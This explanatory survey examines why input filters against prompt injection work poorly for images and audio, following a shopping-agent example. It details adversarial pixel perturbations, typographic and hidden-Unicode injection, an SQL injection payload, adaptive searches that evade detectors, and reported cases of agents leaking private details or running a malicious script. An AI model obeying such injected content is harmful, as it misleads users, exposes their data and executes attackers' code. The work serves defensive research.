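# Why input filtering breaks down for images and audio

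## What an input filter for an agent has to do

An input filter is any step that blocks, rewrites or cleans content from an untrusted source before an AI model reads it. Programmers have long used filters to keep hostile text out of databases and web pages, and AI developers now put them in front of models that also take in images and audio. Filters matter most for agents, which are models that act through tools. An agent might search the web, send an email, or click on a web page it sees as a screenshot. An agent that works from screenshots usually runs on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and produces text, including the commands that operate its tools.

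Suppose a user asks such an agent to buy a product from an online shop. The page has the layout that *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used to test filters. It is 960 pixels wide and 540 high, with a header, a search box that names the product the user wants, and five product cards. Each card shows a photo of 176 × 176 pixels above a product number, a price and a rating. The agent has to pick one card. The shop is honest, but third-party sellers supply the photos and text, and one of them wants the agent to buy the wrong product.

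*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) describes an attack in which a seller uploads one product photo to an online shop but can't control its position on the page, the rival products beside it, or the shop's code. Seip and Hein changed the photo so slightly that people would either miss the change or take it for poor image quality. On their mock shop, the agent then chose that product in 83.7% of runs, up from 20%. The attacker needed a copy of the agent's model, or of the open model from which a company had built its agent. Limiting the agent to a list of trusted websites would not have stopped the attack, because the shop itself was legitimate.

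### What the model receives

A screenshot reaches the model as a grid of numbers. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, which are normally whole numbers from 0 to 255. The screenshot of the shop page has 960 × 540 × 3 = 1,555,200 values, and one product photo makes up 92,928 of them, about 6%.

The language model at the core of a VLM works on vectors, which are long lists of numbers. For text, a tokenizer cuts the string into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up one vector for each. Images need an extra stage, which the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes for the open model family behind Lin and colleagues' agent. A vision encoder turns small patches of the picture into features, and a small network then merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token, a vector of the same length as those for text. *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark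 for VLMs that read long texts as images, gives the number of visual tokens as height × width / (16 × 16 × 4), or one for every 32 × 32 pixels. The shop page therefore becomes about 506 visual tokens, roughly 30 of which cover the seller's photo.

Commercial models follow similar rules. OpenAI's recent models divide the image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels, rounding up at the edges, which gives 30 × 17 = 510 patches for this page. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives a rule of one token per 28 × 28 pixels, or 35 × 20 = 700 tokens for the same page.

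Sound goes through much the same process. A digital recording is a sequence of samples, each a measurement of the sound wave at one instant. The model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) takes 16,000 samples per second, calculates how much energy falls into each of 128 frequency bands, and produces one vector for about every 160 milliseconds. Ten seconds of speech is 160,000 samples, which the model turns into about 62 vectors. Text, images and sound then form a single sequence, from which the model computes its answer.

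### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is content from a third party that makes a model follow the third party's aim instead of the user's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022 and gives the example of a recruiting system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it, and the model follows that instruction instead of just scoring the CV. Security people call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no access to the AI system and only writes something the system will later read.

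Our seller can do the same in several ways. The product description can carry the instruction as ordinary text. The photo can carry it as written words, plain or faint, which is called typographic injection. Or the seller can use an adversarial perturbation, a computed change to the pixel values that alters the model's output while the photo looks much the same. Seip and Hein's altered photo is an example. It concentrates the model's attention, the mechanism that weights the parts of its input, on the seller's product. Because the photo contains no instruction, a filter that searches for commands would not catch it.

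Why does the model not simply ignore orders from strangers? Nothing in its input marks them reliably as strangers' orders. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a token gets the same vector whether the developer wrote it or an attacker did. They then ask how well any procedure could guess from a vector alone which side it came from. If both sides are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

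½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sides' vectors differ in distribution, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. At TV = 0.9 the best guesser is still wrong 5% of the time. For single tokens some overlap is certain, because instructions and data use many of the same words. Deeper in the network, where a vector also reflects its context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it, so there the result is only as good as the assumption.

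Developers wrap each part of the input in tags that name its source, such as the user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how models process these tags internally. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical passages in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then tested the classifiers on a conversation that included passages in the style of the model's own private reasoning. On average, these passages were given an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% without tags, and 85% in user tags. The tags hardly affected the result, which depended on the style of the text.

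That experiment used text only, and images may differ somewhat. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai et al., 2026) reports that current vision-language models read words in a picture well but do not necessarily follow them over an explicit request from the user. One explanation it offers is that models get less training in following instructions through images than through text. This tendency does not reliably protect them, since the paper's own attack had some success against every model tested. Instructions and data are even harder to separate in audio. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) points out that a voice assistant may receive the user's spoken command and the recording it should work on through the same audio input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation of instructions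 from data as an open research problem and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics.

One advantage of an input filter is that it runs before the model, when the system may still have a record of who supplied what. A browser has a record of which image file came from which seller, but a screenshot does not preserve that information. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) note in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that visual agents in general receive both trusted and untrusted signs as pixels, with no record of their origin. A filter that receives only the finished screenshot has to treat the whole page as suspect, including the shop's own buttons.

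### Discrete and continuous inputs

Text is discrete. It is a string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and after tokenizing it is a string from a finite vocabulary, of 250,000 tokens in the case of Qwen3.5-Omni. Two strings are either equal or different. A filter can search for a given string, find every copy and delete it, and nothing of it remains. (Whether that is enough is another question, because an attacker can always rephrase.)

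Pixel values are whole numbers too, so the number of possible photos is also finite, but it is too large for that to be useful. Suppose the seller can move each of the photo's 92,928 values up or down by at most 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. If no value is near the ends of the scale, each has 17 options and the photo has 17 to the power of 92,928 versions, a number with more than 114,000 digits. They all look the same to a shopper. No blocklist can cover them, and the filter has no particular piece of the picture to delete. In practice the input is continuous, and both the attacker and the filter can adjust it by tiny amounts in any direction.

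The model can respond differently to different versions. Suppose one part of it scores the seller's card by multiplying each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. The seller could raise each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lower each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each of the 92,928 changes would then raise the score, for a total increase of 92,928 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 29. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.1. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often behave enough like one when the input changes only slightly. Anyone with a copy of the model can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel value.

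Researchers took an early interest in images as a way to attack models. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and Choquette-Choo (2023) used altered images to steer multimodal models into harmful output, when the automated text attacks then available were too weak to do so reliably. They suspected that this reflected weak attacks rather than robust text models.

Some audio models round each piece of sound to the nearest entry in a fixed list of sound tokens. Converting sound to discrete tokens this way does not make it as safe as text, because the attacker still controls the samples that determine which entry is nearest. Chen, Wang and colleagues built their attack to work through this rounding step as well.

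### How to measure a change

Researchers specify how large a change the attacker may make and call this limit the perturbation budget. They commonly measure the change by its ℓ∞ size or its ℓ2 size. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

Suppose three grey pixels have the values 100, 150 and 200. One attacker changes them to 108, 158 and 208. The ℓ∞ size of this change is 8, and the ℓ2 size is √(8² + 8² + 8²), about 13.9. Another attacker changes only the last pixel, to 212, which has size 12 on both measures. The first change is therefore smaller in ℓ∞ but larger in ℓ2.

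Papers usually rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so a limit of 8 steps becomes an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. If the seller changes every value in the product photo by the full 8 steps, the ℓ2 size of the change is 8/255 × √92,928, or about 9.6. This conversion matters when comparing filters, because a guarantee that looks generous in one measure can be weak in the other.

Neither measure matches human perception well. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which uses both, acknowledges that no distance measure captures perceptual similarity perfectly. Shifting a detailed photo one pixel to the left changes many values a great deal, even though the photo looks the same. Lin and colleagues test two budgets: 8/255, for changes that people hardly notice, and 64/255, a quarter of the full range, for changes that are plainly visible. Even at the larger budget,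 two people who sorted the altered photos by product did at least as well as on clean ones. An agent may be shopping with nobody watching, which gives a seller less reason to keep the changes invisible. A budget of this kind is little use for measuring typographic injection, because a few black letters on a white background change some values by the full 255 and leave the rest unchanged.

### Two demands

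A filter has to remove the attacker's influence while keeping what the task needs. Doing only one of these is trivial. A filter can stop every attack on a page by blanking it, or preserve every price on the page by changing nothing.

Chang and colleagues show the conflict with a road sign that tells a vehicle to turn right. The sign may lead the vehicle around a roadblock, or an attacker may have put it up to send the vehicle off a cliff. An agent that ignores all signs hits the roadblock, and one that obeys all signs drives off the cliff. The words are the same in both cases, so a filter that checks only the words cannot get both right.

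On the shop page, the agent needs product photos that come from strangers. When Lin and colleagues blanked the photo of the product the user wanted, the agent's accuracy fell to 21%, close to the 20% it would get by picking a card at random. Accuracy stayed at 93.5% when they blanked another product's photo instead. The wanted product's photo is the decisive element, the part of the input on which the decision rests. A filter therefore cannot drop everything that strangers supply. It has to let their photos through in a usable state, along with the small text of the prices and ratings. A filter that blurs or shrinks images conflicts with OpenAI's recommendation to send images at their original resolution for reading text, finding small objects and operating a computer.

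The filter also has to preserve the image's geometry. Claude, Anthropic's model, outputs positions in pixels of the image it processed. If a filter halved the width and height of the page, a click meant for (800, 400) would land at (400, 200) unless the software scaled the coordinates back up.

Four families of filter try to meet both demands. Re-encoding passes the input through a fixed lossy step, such as JPEG compression, resizing, a smaller set of colours or an audio codec, to try to disrupt finely tuned perturbations. Purification adds noise to the input and has a generative model rebuild a clean version. Randomized smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies and takes the majority answer, which guarantees that no change smaller than a provable radius can alter the result. These three methods target small numerical changes, so a sentence printed large enough to read tends to survive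 them for the same reason the price does. Removal of written text looks for words and covers or erases them. It does not remove perturbations, and on a product card it also has to identify which words are the price.

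## Filtering text and code: what works and what does not

Programmers have filtered text for decades, so text filters are the standard for judging filters on images and sound. Text filters are more reliable when the language has stricter rules. For example, a program can completely rule out an attack on a database query, but it can only estimate whether an English sentence is an attack.

### Formal languages

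Suppose the shop has a page where visitors search for a seller by name. The page builds a command in SQL, the language most databases use, by pasting the name between two quotation marks:

```
SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE seller = 'Anna'
```

One visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name. The shop now sends this:

```
SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE seller = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

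The visitor's first quotation mark closes the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Because '1' always equals '1', the database returns every product. That is harmless here, but the same trick on a table of customers would expose every customer's record.

A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command first, with a placeholder where the name will go:

```
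SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE seller = ?
```

The database parses this query before it receives any data, fixing its structure as a comparison between the seller column and one value. The visitor's text arrives separately and can only supply that value. The database searches for a seller whose name is the 12 characters `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none. As the NCSC post points out, the database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction. Nobody has to recognise the attack, and a name like O'Brien still works. Placeholders only work for values, though, so if a visitor can choose a column to sort by, the programmer has to check that choice against a list of permitted columns.

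HTML is harder to filter because the shop may want sellers to format their descriptions, so some of their markup has to work. An HTML sanitizer parses the description into a tree of elements and keeps only those on an allowed list, such as paragraphs, bold text and links to ordinary web addresses. It drops everything else, including scripts, and converts the tree back to HTML. An allowed list is safer than a list of forbidden elements because it also excludes elements the sanitizer's author didn't think of. The weak point is the parsing, because browsers repair broken HTML in complicated ways. Attackers have found inputs that a sanitizer parses as harmless but that become a script when the browser parses them again, though developers can fix each of these bugs.

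Language models have some formal syntax, in the form of special tokens that developers use to mark where, for example, a user's turn begins. Some tokenizers also produce these tokens when the same markers appear as text inside a document. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compares this to SQL injection. The fix is similar too, since the tokenizer can encode markers in untrusted text as ordinary characters. This stops an attacker from forging the real marker, but a passage can still sound like the user or the developer, and Ye and colleagues found that models relied much more on style than on tags.

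### Cleaning up characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has about 160,000 characters, and many of them look alike or are invisible. An attacker can evade a filter that searches for a certain word by writing the word in the full-width letters made for East Asian typesetting, or by putting a zero-width space in the middle. Unicode also has a block of invisible "tag" characters that mirrors the English alphabet, so an attacker can write a whole sentence that people cannot see but a tokenizer still receives.

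A filter can deal with most of this in two steps. It first normalises the text, replacing variants of a character with one standard version. NFKC, the strongest common form of normalisation, turns full-width letters, joined letters and decorative mathematical letters into plain ones. The filter then deletes invisible characters. On an English product page, this usually removes nothing a reader needs.

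Normalising text and removing invisible characters can damage legitimate content. NFKC turns 10² into 102, which is a serious error in a product specification. Persian spelling uses an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, inside many words. A related character holds together emoji made of several people, and the flags of England, Scotland and Wales contain the same tag characters that attackers use to hide sentences. Normalisation also leaves the Cyrillic letter "а" alone, because it is a different letter from the Latin "a". Catching that swap takes a separate table of look-alikes, and applying it would damage genuine Russian text.

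A developer can list these exceptions in advance and test for them. After the clean-up, an attacker can only give the agent orders in visible words.

### Cutting instructions out of prose

English grammar doesn't show who is entitled to give an order. Recipes, manuals and returns policies are full of commands, so a filter that deleted every command would ruin them.

A list of suspicious phrases can still work well against attacks its author expected. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) examined models that write training questions and answers from documents. When a document contained text such as a refusal template or a fake system message, the models obeyed it 88% of the time on average. A filter based on keywords and text patterns cut this to 13% and kept nearly all the clean text. But nobody had reworded the passages to get past the filter.

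More elaborate filters try to find injections by their effect. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that an injection only works if a model obeys it. The filter gives the untrusted text to a small open model and tells it to follow any instructions in the text. The model generates a single token, and the filter measures the attention from that token to each token of the text. It averages this attention within each layer and uses the highest average as the score for that token of the text. It then smooths the scores along the text, merges nearby peaks, and deletes the strongest group if its score passes a threshold. It does this up to five times in case there are several injections. Wording that a model is more likely to obey also tends to draw more attention, so making an injection more effective tends to make it easier to detect.

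Geng and colleagues tested the filter on six sets of long documents. Without it, attacks succeeded in 27% to 100% of cases, depending on the documents and the attack. With it, no attack succeeded in more than 4% of cases. Results on clean documents stayed the same, since the filter removed less than one token from them on average. When documents did contain an attack, about 20% of the tokens the filter deleted were not part of it. This hardly affected summaries, but the score on a code-completion task fell from 0.42 on clean inputs to between 0.35 and 0.40 on attacked inputs after filtering.

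Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, built a filter called SONAR that compares each sentence with the user's request. It uses a classifier that estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For a request I and a sentence S, SONAR calculates

a = P(I implies S) − P(I contradicts S)

c = P(S contradicts I).

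An ordinary fact about a product should score near zero on both a and c. A sentence that tries to replace the request should have a low a and a high c. SONAR converts each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the document's average, and adds the z-score of c to the z-score of −a. It marks sentences whose total is unusually high for that document, along with any that read like commands. It then removes the marked sentences and any neighbouring sentences that also conflict with the request or are closely tied to a marked one.

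Comparing sentences within one document helps a filter catch mild wording. Suppose four sentences in a product description have c = 0.02 and a fifth has c = 0.20. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 would let all five through. But the average is 0.056 and the standard deviation is 0.072, so the fifth sentence stands out at 2 standard deviations above the average.

On a set of short writing and question-answering tasks, SONAR reduced the attack success rate to below 2% for a Llama model. On a benchmark task involving computer code, 15% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 83% without a filter. Even if no sentence looks suspicious, SONAR removes the most suspicious one. The clean texts in the short tasks averaged only 2.2 sentences, so this is a large cut, yet the models' score for sticking to the user's task fell by only about 4 percentage points. By design, that score doesn't measure whether the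 answer is factually right, so it could miss the loss of an important detail, such as the price in a product listing.

A filter can also use a second language model to rewrite the text. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, put such a model between an agent and its tools. It receives the user's task and each tool's output, then passes on the output without anything that looks like an injection. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated email, chat, travel and banking tools, some of which return injected text. With GPT-4o as the agent, the filter reduced attack success from 57.7% to zero. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 83.0% to 74.1%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks on which the agent repeatedly did worse with the filter, and found that the filter was at fault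 in two. In the other seven, the filter had kept the necessary information and the agent made a mistake.

They then attacked their own filter in three stages, using AgentDojo's chat tasks. Standard injections never worked. Injections disguised as harmless metadata raised the success rate to 12.5%. For the remaining cases, a language model that had been told about the filter rewrote the injection up to ten times, using each failure to revise the next attempt, which raised the total to 30%. That is still substantial, but much lower than the 75.5% they measured for a rival filter.

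Another system, *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026), depends less on judging prose. It uses fixed rules to delete forged chat turns, sentences that address the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's account number has changed. It also checks where each action goes. An email or payment can normally go only to a destination that the user named or that a tool returned in a dedicated field, such as an email's sender. An address in the body of a message does not count, however persuasive the message is. Across three models and 2,847 attacked cases from AgentDojo, the standard attack never redirected an action when the defence was in place. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 30.5% of the time on average. When there was no attack, the agents completed 52.2% of tasks with the defence and 54.0% without it.

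This result does not show that the text rules are reliable, because one of them targets the template that the benchmark's standard attack uses. In a separate test with one of the models, the destination check kept attack success at zero without the text rules. The rules mainly helped the agent finish its work, because it spent no time on injections it never read. The protection came from typed fields, which resemble the placeholders in a parameterised query. It covers only destinations, so it does not stop a seller from getting the agent to pick the wrong one of five products, which requires no redirection.

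### Detectors and attackers who adapt

Many companies instead use a detector, which classifies a whole input as safe or unsafe and blocks it if it is unsafe. Detectors are easy to add because they need no changes to the model. Most are small language models trained on harmless text and known injections. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that these classifiers rely heavily on patterns from known attacks, such as the word "ignore". They therefore flag innocent text that contains these patterns and miss attacks that avoid them. Blocking also stops the user's task, so an attacker can cause disruption just by triggering the detector.

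Long documents make detection harder, since an injection may be one sentence among thousands of words. Geng and colleagues tested three detectors on their documents. Meta's PromptGuard raised no false alarms but missed 50% to 99% of the injections. The other two flagged every document, including the clean ones.

These tests used existing attacks, but a real attacker can see an attack fail and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences this way, including four detectors. Against the detectors, one language model wrote candidate injections and a second scored how close each came to working. The first model, which also saw the detector's verdict and confidence score, then improved on earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per case. The table shows the results on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent.

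| Detector | User tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median tries until first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but failed against the adaptive search in 71% of cases, and the agent completed about half as many tasks as it did without a detector. PromptGuard barely reduced task completion but stopped almost no attacks. The detectors raised the median number of tries before the first success by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 3.5, excluding cases where the search never succeeded. A stronger agent, GPT-5 Mini, helped somewhat, with the search succeeding in 49% to 81% of cases, depending on the detector.

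People did even better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

Many of the successful injections got past the detectors because they contained no threats and did not try to cancel the user's instructions. One that Protect AI's detector missed read like an office memo, in which deleting a certain file was part of the company's procedure for moving a meeting. Some companies do have procedures like that, so a detector that blocks every such memo also blocks real ones, and the detectors in the table were already blocking too much. As with Chang and colleagues' road sign, a real memo differs from a fake one in who wrote it and why, which the words do not show.

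Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful but limited part of a defence, because detectors are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. That seems fair for a shop where most dishonest sellers will copy an injection they found online, but detectors are little help against a seller who is willing to make 50 attempts.

Their results also cast doubt on the low figures for the newer sanitizers. Geng and colleagues and Datta and colleagues attacked their own filters and succeeded at most 4% and 2.4% of the time, respectively. But their automated attacks relied on gradients, which estimate how the model's output would change if a word changed, and they devised the other attacks by hand. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend searching with rewritten text. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates adaptive attacks,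 likewise cites a comparison in which a search without gradients did better. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who found the 30% success rate, had a language model rewrite the injections. The difference in success rates may therefore be due as much to the attacks as to the filters.

Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY against injections from *PISmith* (2026), which trains a language model to attack defences by rewarding it for successful injections. The injections succeeded 56.8% of the time against an undefended agent and 0.6% against SPILLWAY. But they were made in advance and replayed, so the attacking model could not learn from SPILLWAY's responses.

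### What text has over images

One advantage text filters have over image filters is that text uses a finite set of characters. A developer can decide whether to keep, replace or delete each character, and can check that the filter does so, but can't do the same for every possible version of a seller's photo.

A filter can also delete text without changing what surrounds it. For example, it can cut a sentence from a product description and leave the price in the next sentence intact. But if a perturbation is spread over every pixel of a product photo, including those that show the product, a filter has to change the whole photo to remove it.

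People can read what a text filter removed. If customers complain that the agent ignores a seller's delivery terms, a developer can open the log, find the deleted sentence and correct the rule. SPILLWAY also uses its record automatically. If a destination appears in deleted text, the model that reviews blocked actions cannot approve that destination. A log of pixel changes would mostly look like noise, and a developer could not tell whether the filter had removed an attack or just some fine detail.

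Finally, text is harder to attack by calculation because it can't be changed in small steps the way pixel values can. Replacing a single word can change the meaning completely. Nasr and colleagues cite a well-known gradient attack that takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find a 20-token suffix. They report that even their own methods are less reliable than the standard attacks on images. But this advantage is shrinking. Their search used a language model to write plausible sentences instead of calculating individual tokens, and it typically needed a few dozen tries.

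Even with these advantages, prose lacks the separation between instructions and data that makes a parameterised query safe. This is still true when a filter extracts the words from an image and passes them to a text detector. A theorem from cryptography also shows that, for some models, no filter much weaker than the model itself can be reliable.

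## Choosing which image attacks the filter must stop

A dishonest seller can use a product photo to attack our shopping agent, either by computing an adversarial perturbation or by writing words into the picture. The two attacks need different filters because a perturbation depends on fine pixel values, while written words depend on legible shapes. Chang and colleagues make the same division and group symbols with words, so a filter that looks only for letters would miss some of these attacks.

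Which attack matters more depends mostly on the agent's model. Words written in an image have worked against both open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which the public can use only through the company's service. Perturbations work very well against agents built on open-weight models but have so far mostly failed against closed ones.

### Following the gradient

Suppose the seller wants the agent to output a particular string y, such as the command to click on the seller's card. The model gives every possible output a probability, so the seller can measure how far the attack is from working:

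L(δ) = −log P(y | page with photo x + δ).

Here x is the original photo and δ is the change to it. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If y has five tokens and each has a probability of 1%, L is about 23. If the seller raises each token's probability to 90%, L falls to about 0.5, and the whole string has a probability of 59%.

To lower L, the seller has to know which way to move each of the photo's 92,928 values. Testing them one by one would take 92,928 runs of the model. But a seller who has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can use backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train networks, to find the slope of L for every pixel value at once. This takes roughly as much computation as a few runs. The list of slopes is called the gradient. For a small change, the slopes act like the weights in the earlier weighted-sum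 example, so the seller lowers L most by shifting every value by the full ℓ∞ budget in the direction that lowers L. The slopes change as the picture changes, so in practice attackers take many small steps and recalculate the gradient each time.

Words can't be changed in small steps. An attacker can calculate a gradient for the vector that represents a word, but following it leads to a point between words. Zhu (2025) points out in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* that the attacker then has to round to the nearest existing token, which isn't necessary with images. Rounding can undo the gain, because the gradient is a poor predictor of what happens when the attacker jumps to a different word. Trying every combination isn't feasible either, because a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰⁸ strings of 20 tokens.

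Carlini and colleagues measured this difference in 2023. They tried two automated text attacks on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic output, and the better one succeeded 8% of the time with 30 tokens. To find out whether the model was robust or the attack was weak, they tested the attacks on an older model, GPT-2, using cases that a brute-force search had already solved. The better attack solved 11% of them, and 31% with ten times as many tokens. Their image attacks made all four models they tested produce toxic text every time. The average change had an ℓ2 size between 0.86 and 3.91, while a budget of 8/255 on our seller's photo allows up to 9.6. Their starting images were random noise and the models are now old, but the reason images were easier to attack has not changed.

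### Writing words the model can read

Typographic injection doesn't require the model's weights. The attacker needs a model that can read the words and is willing to act on them.

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, published by Chaikin and Sahib in October 2025, describes a working attack on Perplexity's Comet browser. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Comet's assistant lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask questions about it. Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in an image as faint light blue text on a yellow background. When a user took a screenshot, the assistant read the instructions and followed them, using the browser's tools. A filter on the page's text would have missed the instructions because they existed only as pixels. The post demonstrates the attack but gives no success rate. Chaikin and Sahib couldn't tell whether Comet extracted the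 words with separate text-recognition software. If it did, the model received them as ordinary text.

Some models are less likely to comply with a request in an image than with the same request typed. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, gave four models 1,000 harmful requests, both as typed text and as black text on a white image. GPT-4o complied with 36% of the typed requests but at most 8% of those in images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 47% of the typed requests and at most 22% of those in images. For Qwen3-VL-4B there was almost no difference. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses this gap as a defence by turning untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. On one set of attacks, this cut the success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro from 98.2% to 55.4%, which is still far too high for the defence to be reliable.

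Balakrishnan and colleagues also varied the size of the letters. Claude complied with about 1% of requests at a font size of 6 pixels and 22% at 10 pixels, and larger letters did not raise the rate further. The user in this test told the model to follow the image, so these rates don't carry over to prompt injection, where the attacker's words compete with the user's request. Even so, an attacker's words can be about as small as the small print on a web page, so a filter that makes them unreadable may also hide legitimate text, such as a price.

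Written instructions can also work when they are faint enough to fit within the budgets that researchers use for perturbations. Zhu wrote instructions into 500 photos of cats and dogs, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. The target, LLaVA-NeXT-72B, had to choose the animal's breed from four options, and it normally got 91% right. With the faint text, it gave Zhu's chosen wrong answer 37.6% of the time, and 76.6% of the time at a budget of 32/255. Perturbations computed on a smaller model with the same vision encoder reached at most 7.8% and 12.6% at these budgets. Computing them on the large model itself would have been a stronger test of perturbations, but Zhu did not have the computing power.

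In Zhu's preliminary tests, open models with up to 32 billion parameters could read an instruction in a picture but didn't follow it. Newer models do follow such instructions, and some of that size do so readily.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, created images containing text that becomes readable only when the image shrinks. On average, four closed models missed the text at 512 × 512 pixels but read it at 64 × 64 in 59% of cases. The threat is narrow for now. The rate fell to 18% at 128 × 128 and 7% at 224 × 224, and these figures count how often models read the text, not how often they obeyed it. In tests on web agents, the images changed the agents' behaviour only about 4% of the time. But a filter that shrinks images heavily could make such text readable, so a check for written words should run on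 the image at the size the model will receive.

### Attacks on closed models

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on three closed and three open-weight models, using 100 document images, each paired with a user's question. The attacker controlled only the image and tried to make the model call a tool unrelated to the question. An attempt succeeded only if the model called the attacker's chosen tool with exactly the intended arguments. In a separate test, the attacker tried to obtain a private detail about the user that the developer's instructions told the model to keep secret.

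Chen and colleagues tried three methods that compute perturbations on other models. Two never succeeded, even with no limit on how far they could change the pixels. One of these used small models from the Qwen and InternVL families and still failed against larger models from the same families. The third obtained the tool call in at most 10% of cases and the private detail in at most 1%.

Written text did much better. At the top of each document, Chen and colleagues added one line that showed the output they wanted instead of describing a task. Another language model then rewrote the line for up to 50 rounds, trying 32 versions per round and using the target model's responses to improve them. The table compares this method with an ordinary written instruction.

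| Model | Tool call, ordinary instruction | Tool call, refined text | Private detail, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 85% | 82% |

The search made the most difference on the two most resistant models. Without it, wording from earlier successes triggered the tool call in only 6% of cases on both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Successful attacks took a median of 17 rounds on Claude, compared with one on Gemini. A seller who uploads a photo and waits for a sale can't observe the shopper's agent this closely, but could first refine the text on the same model through its public service. When Chen and colleagues moved refined text to a different document with a different question, it worked in 30% of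 cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini. Text refined against Claude worked in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini.

Whether the attack can stay hidden from people also depends on the model. As Chen and colleagues lowered the contrast between the text and its background, the success rate on Claude and GPT-5.5 fell from 47% to zero, but on Gemini it never fell below 77%.

An image can also help an attack that fails as text alone. Chen and colleagues simulated an agent connected to a public chat channel, where a stranger tries to make it overwrite one of its configuration files. The agent's instructions told it not to obey outside content. On GPT-5.5, text messages alone never succeeded, even after a long search, but a text message with an image succeeded in 90% of cases. On Gemini, text alone succeeded in 32% of cases and text with an image in 100%. Chen and colleagues then used one message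 and one image to make a real agent of this kind, running on Gemini, download and run a malicious script. Separate text and image filters could each check only half of such an attack.

These rates are uncertain, partly because the document tests put the image in the user's message. Chen and colleagues expect the attack to be weaker when the image comes from a tool, as a web agent's screenshot might. Newer models have also come out since the tests. The ranking of the attacks will probably hold up better than the exact percentages.

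### Agents built on open-weight models

The picture is different when the attacker can download the model. Because Seip and Hein couldn't control where their photo would appear on the page, they couldn't aim for a click at one particular spot. They aimed instead to increase

s = attention to the photo ÷ attention to the whole screenshot,

where both amounts come from the model's own attention scores while it writes its answer. On our shop page, evenly spread attention would give s = 6%, the photo's share of the visual tokens. Seip and Hein used the gradient to raise the average logarithm of s while keeping every pixel value within 8/255 of the original.

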